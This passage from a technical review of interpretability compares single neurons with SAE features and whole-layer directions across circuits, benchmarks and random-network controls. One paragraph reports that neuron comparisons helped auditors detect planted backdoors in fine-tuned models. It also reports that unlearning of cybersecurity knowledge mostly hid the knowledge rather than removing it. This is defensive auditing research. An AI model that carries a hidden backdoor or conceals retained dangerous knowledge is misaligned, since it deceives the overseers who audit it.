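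### The limits of template sentences

The test sentences follow the same four templates as the training sentences, so a circuit could do well on them and still fail on questions, or on sentences with a long subject or two verbs.

Mean ablation also preserves information that is the same in every sentence of a template. The next word is always a verb, so a neuron that prepares the model for verbs in general has about the same activation in each sentence. Replacing that activation with its average barely changes it, so the neuron keeps working even when it isn't in the circuit. The 200 neurons are therefore enough to choose between two forms of a verb when this shared information is left in place. Averaging over varied text would remove more information, and the circuit might have to be larger.

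Arora and colleagues also chose neurons without the paired sentences, by comparing each activation with zero. With integrated gradients, circuits made of hidden units were again much smaller than those made of the alternatives, and RelP made them smaller still. The method can therefore be used on sentences that have no natural counterpart. But the test sentences still came from the same templates, so the experiment doesn't show how large a circuit for natural text would be.

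They also applied the method to a different kind of task, with 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with high scores in the chat-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. They sorted these into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital.

Multiplying a group's activations by a suitable number between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. For most of the 50 questions, scaling a single neuron in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

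This effect is far larger than the one Niu and colleagues got from their number neurons, and it shows that a single neuron can sometimes determine an answer. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and selected a multiplier for each group. Multiplying an activation by −4 also pushes a neuron well outside its usual range, so its normal effect on the output may be smaller.

### Single neurons as detectors and steering vectors

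Interventions can also be useful without a full explanation of the model. The second part of Shone and Dunlap's study tests whether a single neuron's activation can replace a trained classifier that detects harmful text, and whether its output vector can replace a trained steering vector that changes how a model behaves.

Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based on the passages that activate each neuron most, automatic descriptions of its inputs, and the words that the J-lens finds for its output vector. Neither method needed labelled examples.

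The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is unsurprising, because a trained classifier can combine many activations and cancel out what is irrelevant.

Steering with the neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. Steering doesn't require a neuron to respond to every example of a concept, because the analyst decides when to add its output vector. A neuron that doesn't activate on half of all harmful passages can still have a useful output vector. Matching trained methods is a modest standard, though, since prompting beat all the steering methods that Wu and colleagues tested.

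Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the original models. Some of the fine-tuned models contained planted backdoors, which make a model behave differently when a trigger appears. The comparison helped an auditor find such hidden behaviours from the weights.

Shone and Dunlap used the same approach to study "unlearning", which is supposed to make a model forget dangerous information, in this case about cybersecurity. Researchers usually judge unlearning by whether the model still answers questions on the topic correctly. Most of the methods in this study lowered the model's accuracy but appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

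## Comparing evaluations across the two approaches

Alammar reported a probe's accuracy, Geva's annotators counted patterns in text, and Arora and colleagues measured a circuit's faithfulness. All three got good results, but they used different models and measures, so the results help little in deciding whether to study single neurons or whole layers.

### What the common measures leave out

| Measure | What it measures | Mostly reported for | What can be wrong despite a good score |
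|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | how often a probe predicts the right label | whole layers, ranked lists of neurons | the model may not use the information |
| Selectivity | accuracy on real labels minus accuracy on random ones | whole layers, ranked lists of neurons | the model may still not use the information |
| Agreement rate | how often a neuron's top output word is the word that followed its strongest example | single neurons | the neuron may behave differently on its other inputs |
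| Human pattern counts | how many shared patterns people see in a unit's top examples | single neurons | people may see as many patterns for random directions |
| Simulation score | how well a description predicts activations | single neurons, learned features | the description may be wrong about rare texts or about the unit's effect |
| Change in perplexity | how much an edit worsens the model's predictions | edits to neurons or directions | the edit may have damaged much more than the intended property |
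| Faithfulness | how much of a behaviour remains when only the circuit keeps its activations | lists of neurons or features | nobody may understand the units, and others may be able to replace them |

Some of these measures inherently favour one approach. A probe can ignore any input it doesn't need, so with enough training data a probe on a whole layer will do at least as well as one on any part of it. Higher accuracy for the layer is therefore not an argument against studying neurons. Pattern counts and simulation scores favour individual neurons, because they only work for units with a single activation per token.

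Vijayakumar complained in 2022 that methods had no standard measures for comparing findings, which limited each result to the model or task that produced it. Studies with human annotators had no common procedure either, and nobody knows the correct description of a real neuron. Vijayakumar also pointed out that studies of the top few neurons did not account for the information they discarded.

Researchers have since standardised parts of the evaluation. SAEBench, a public test suite, runs the same tests on any sparse autoencoder, and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compares several kinds of units on the same tasks. Neither uses selectivity or agreement rates, so many older results still have nothing to be compared with.

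### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with fixed datasets, a private test set and public leaderboards. One part scores circuits. The other scores methods for finding where a model stores an intermediate result, and it compares plain coordinates with learned features.

To compute 17 + 25, a model might add 7 and 5, store the carried one, and use it to get 42. To test a claim about where the one is stored, the benchmark runs a second sum with nothing to carry, such as 30 + 47, and copies the values of the relevant units from that run into the first. If the claim is right, the model should now answer 32. The score is the share of such pairs that produce the expected answer. For some pairs the expected answer is the original one, so a method can't score well just by disrupting the model.

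All methods start from the same vector but divide it differently. The simplest copies the whole vector. Three others use a trained mask to select plain coordinates, SAE features or principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most). The last, distributed alignment search, uses the expected answers to train its own directions. These are some of the scores for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers:

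| Units | Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question (%) | Carried one (%) | Continent of a city (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained directions | 74 | 54 | 75 |
| Plain coordinates | 69 | 47 | 68 |
| Principal components | 72 | 37 | 62 |
| SAE features | 55 | 38 | 64 |
| Whole vector | 47 | 35 | 53 |

Trained directions did best, which isn't surprising, because their training maximises the score that the benchmark reports. Plain coordinates had a higher average than SAE features in every comparison, though sometimes by only one point. The gap narrows if each method can use its best layer. For the carried one in addition, coordinates then score 58% and SAE features 55%. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons for this purpose.

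However, they use "neuron" for any coordinate of any hidden vector. The vectors came from the residual stream, or from attention heads in GPT-2, so none of the coordinates was a feed-forward hidden unit. The result counts against SAE features, since the axes of the residual stream have no special role in the model's computation, but it isn't direct evidence about the neurons that Cammarata or Arora and colleagues study. The score also doesn't depend on how many coordinates the mask selects, so a mask could score well by copying 2,000 of Llama's 4,096, which few people would consider a finding about individual neurons.

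A method can also score well on a shared benchmark because it is too flexible. In the open competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), one team added nonlinear steps to the training of the directions. This raised Llama's average for continents from 75% to 83% or 84%, depending on the version. But a flexible enough method may find a variable that the model doesn't have, much as a powerful probe can learn a task by itself. Arad and colleagues therefore ask for more controls before anyone treats the higher scores as better explanations.

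### Hidden units and learned features on SAEBench

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* evaluates feed-forward neurons and SAE features on SAEBench, treating each neuron as if it were an SAE feature. On sparse probing for properties such as a text's sentiment, neurons in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.876 and SAE features 0.879. In Gemma 2 2B, neurons scored 0.827, SAE features 0.846 and transcoder features 0.854.

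Llama's SAE decomposed the layer's output into about 32,000 features, more than twice the layer's 14,336 neurons. The number of active units also affected the results. When the researchers kept only the ten strongest neurons on each token, Llama's score fell to 0.832, about the same as the 0.837 scored by a randomly initialised version of the model with all its neurons available.

A gap of 0.003 between neurons and features is also too small to be meaningful. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each SAEBench test five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed. A difference between two single runs of sparse probing is reliable only if it reaches about 0.035 with one feature, or 0.012 with five. A newer version of the test, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, can detect differences of 0.004 to 0.008.

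Two SAEBench tests, which remove selected features and check whether this affects only the intended concept, have worse problems than noise. At some settings, both scored SAEs lower the longer they were trained. Chanin also tried the tests on artificial data with known features, where one of the two ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 imperfect ones. Chanin recommends dropping both tests.

Even sound tests can disagree about the winner because they reward different things. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared a layer's most active neurons with transcoder features in several ways:

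| Test | Which units did better |
|---|---|
| Preserving the model's predictions when the units replace the layer | neurons |
| Reconstructing the layer's output | transcoder features |
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets | neurons, or no difference |
| Finding a unit for a common two-word phrase | transcoder features |
| Recognising a unit's strongest examples | about equal |
| Recognising examples from its whole range of activation | transcoder features |

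The neurons scored best on the first test only after the researchers trained a linear correction to the neurons' combined output. Without it, the neurons did badly on the first two tests. In the last two rows, neurons look about as clear as learned features until the test includes weaker activations, which may explain part of the dispute over whether neurons are interpretable.

### Good scores from random networks

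A high score for a trained network is weak evidence that a method has found something the network learned if the evaluation also gives high scores to a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked this for SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced each model's weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, then trained new SAEs on the randomised models.

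A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge whether the highlighted words in a text were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Measures of how well the SAEs rebuilt the activations were often similar too. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower, so the test can distinguish trained from random versions in some cases.

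A random network can score well because every occurrence of a token still enters it as the same vector. An SAE can therefore learn a feature that fires on "table", for example, and such a feature is very easy to describe. To check that the test could produce low scores, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, and the scores fell to nearly chance level.

In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they mostly still responded to just one token or a few. An average score doesn't show this difference. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score isn't enough to show that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that they learn nothing.

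Another control keeps the trained language model but holds part of the SAE close to random values. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) started an SAE's output directions at random and forced each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. These SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones on descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), and about as well on a test of editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

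This restriction still leaves a lot of room for learning, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 to a real feature at right angles to that starting point. The stricter version, in which the directions could not move at all, is more informative. At one of the settings, its sparse probing score was 0.70, the same as for an ordinary SAE, but its editing score fell to about 0.6, so the editing test showed a difference that sparse probing did not.

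Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by building a model whose correct decomposition they already know. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), each feed-forward output is by design the sum of a few neurons' vectors, so one can check whether other methods recover those vectors. The closest transcoder features were 52.6% more similar to them, on average, than the closest SAE features. This test is a good way to compare transcoders with SAEs, but it can't show that neurons are the right units in an ordinary model, because this model was designed to make them the right units.

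### How to make the comparison fair

An analyst who wants to compare single neurons with directions through the whole layer could proceed as follows:

1. Record the same activations for both, preferably the hidden units h of one layer on the same tokens. An SAE for this comparison should be trained on h, not on the layer's output or the residual stream.
2. Use the same texts to choose the units, and test them on texts that played no part in the choice. Both methods also need a similar amount of tuning. Shafran and colleagues trained SAEs on the same activations as their own method, but with only 100 features each, and had trouble finding settings that left enough features active without making them too dense.
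3. Match the number of units, or report results for many sizes. In the experiments of Fan and colleagues, 30 neurons chosen by difference of means predicted parts of speech with 92% accuracy, and so did 100 random neurons. For gated layers, Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping roughly the 64 strongest neurons per token and counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units.
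4. Run the same test on random neurons and random directions, several times each. This gives a baseline and an estimate of the noise. A randomly initialised model is a useful extra control.
5. Repeat the test on a second dataset of a different kind, without choosing new units.
6. Change the chosen units inside the model and measure the effect on its output. The edits should be of similar size for both methods, and edits to random units should serve as the baseline.

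For circuits, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark handles the third step by measuring faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it. Its two scores are the area under the faithfulness curve and the area between that curve and 1. The second score penalises circuits that produce the behaviour more strongly than the full model does. In the 2025 competition, the best method depended on which score was used.

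### An invented comparison

Suppose one group reports that ten neurons can predict whether a noun is singular or plural with 88% accuracy. Another group reports 93% for 100 SAE features from the same layer. The features seem to have won by 5 points. A third group then runs both methods on the same data with the same numbers of units:

| Number of units | Chosen neurons (%) | Random neurons (%) | Chosen SAE features (%) | Random directions (%) |
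|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88 | 62 | 84 | 60 |
| 100 | 95 | 86 | 93 | 87 |

Neurons now score higher at both sizes, by 4 points with ten units and 2 points with 100. The original comparison mostly measured the effect of having more inputs. A probe on 100 random directions gets 87%, so the 93% result is only 6 points above its baseline, while the 88% from ten neurons is 26 points above its own.

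The third group then tests the ten neurons and ten features on a second dataset, where the neurons again score higher, 85% to 80%. Finally, it copies their values from a plural noun into a singular one and checks whether the model switches from "is" to "are". With edits of the same size, the neurons cause a switch in 12% of sentences, the features in 30%, and random units in 2%. In this example, the neurons are better for detecting plural nouns, and the features are better for changing the verb.

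Matching the number of units also depends on how one counts them. In the earlier example with two neurons, their difference detected grammatical number perfectly, although neither neuron did so alone. This direction outperforms a single neuron if it counts as one unit. It has no advantage if the count includes every neuron it depends on, because a probe on both neurons does just as well. An SAE feature can depend on thousands of neurons, so a comparison should report both the number of directions and the number of neurons they depend on.
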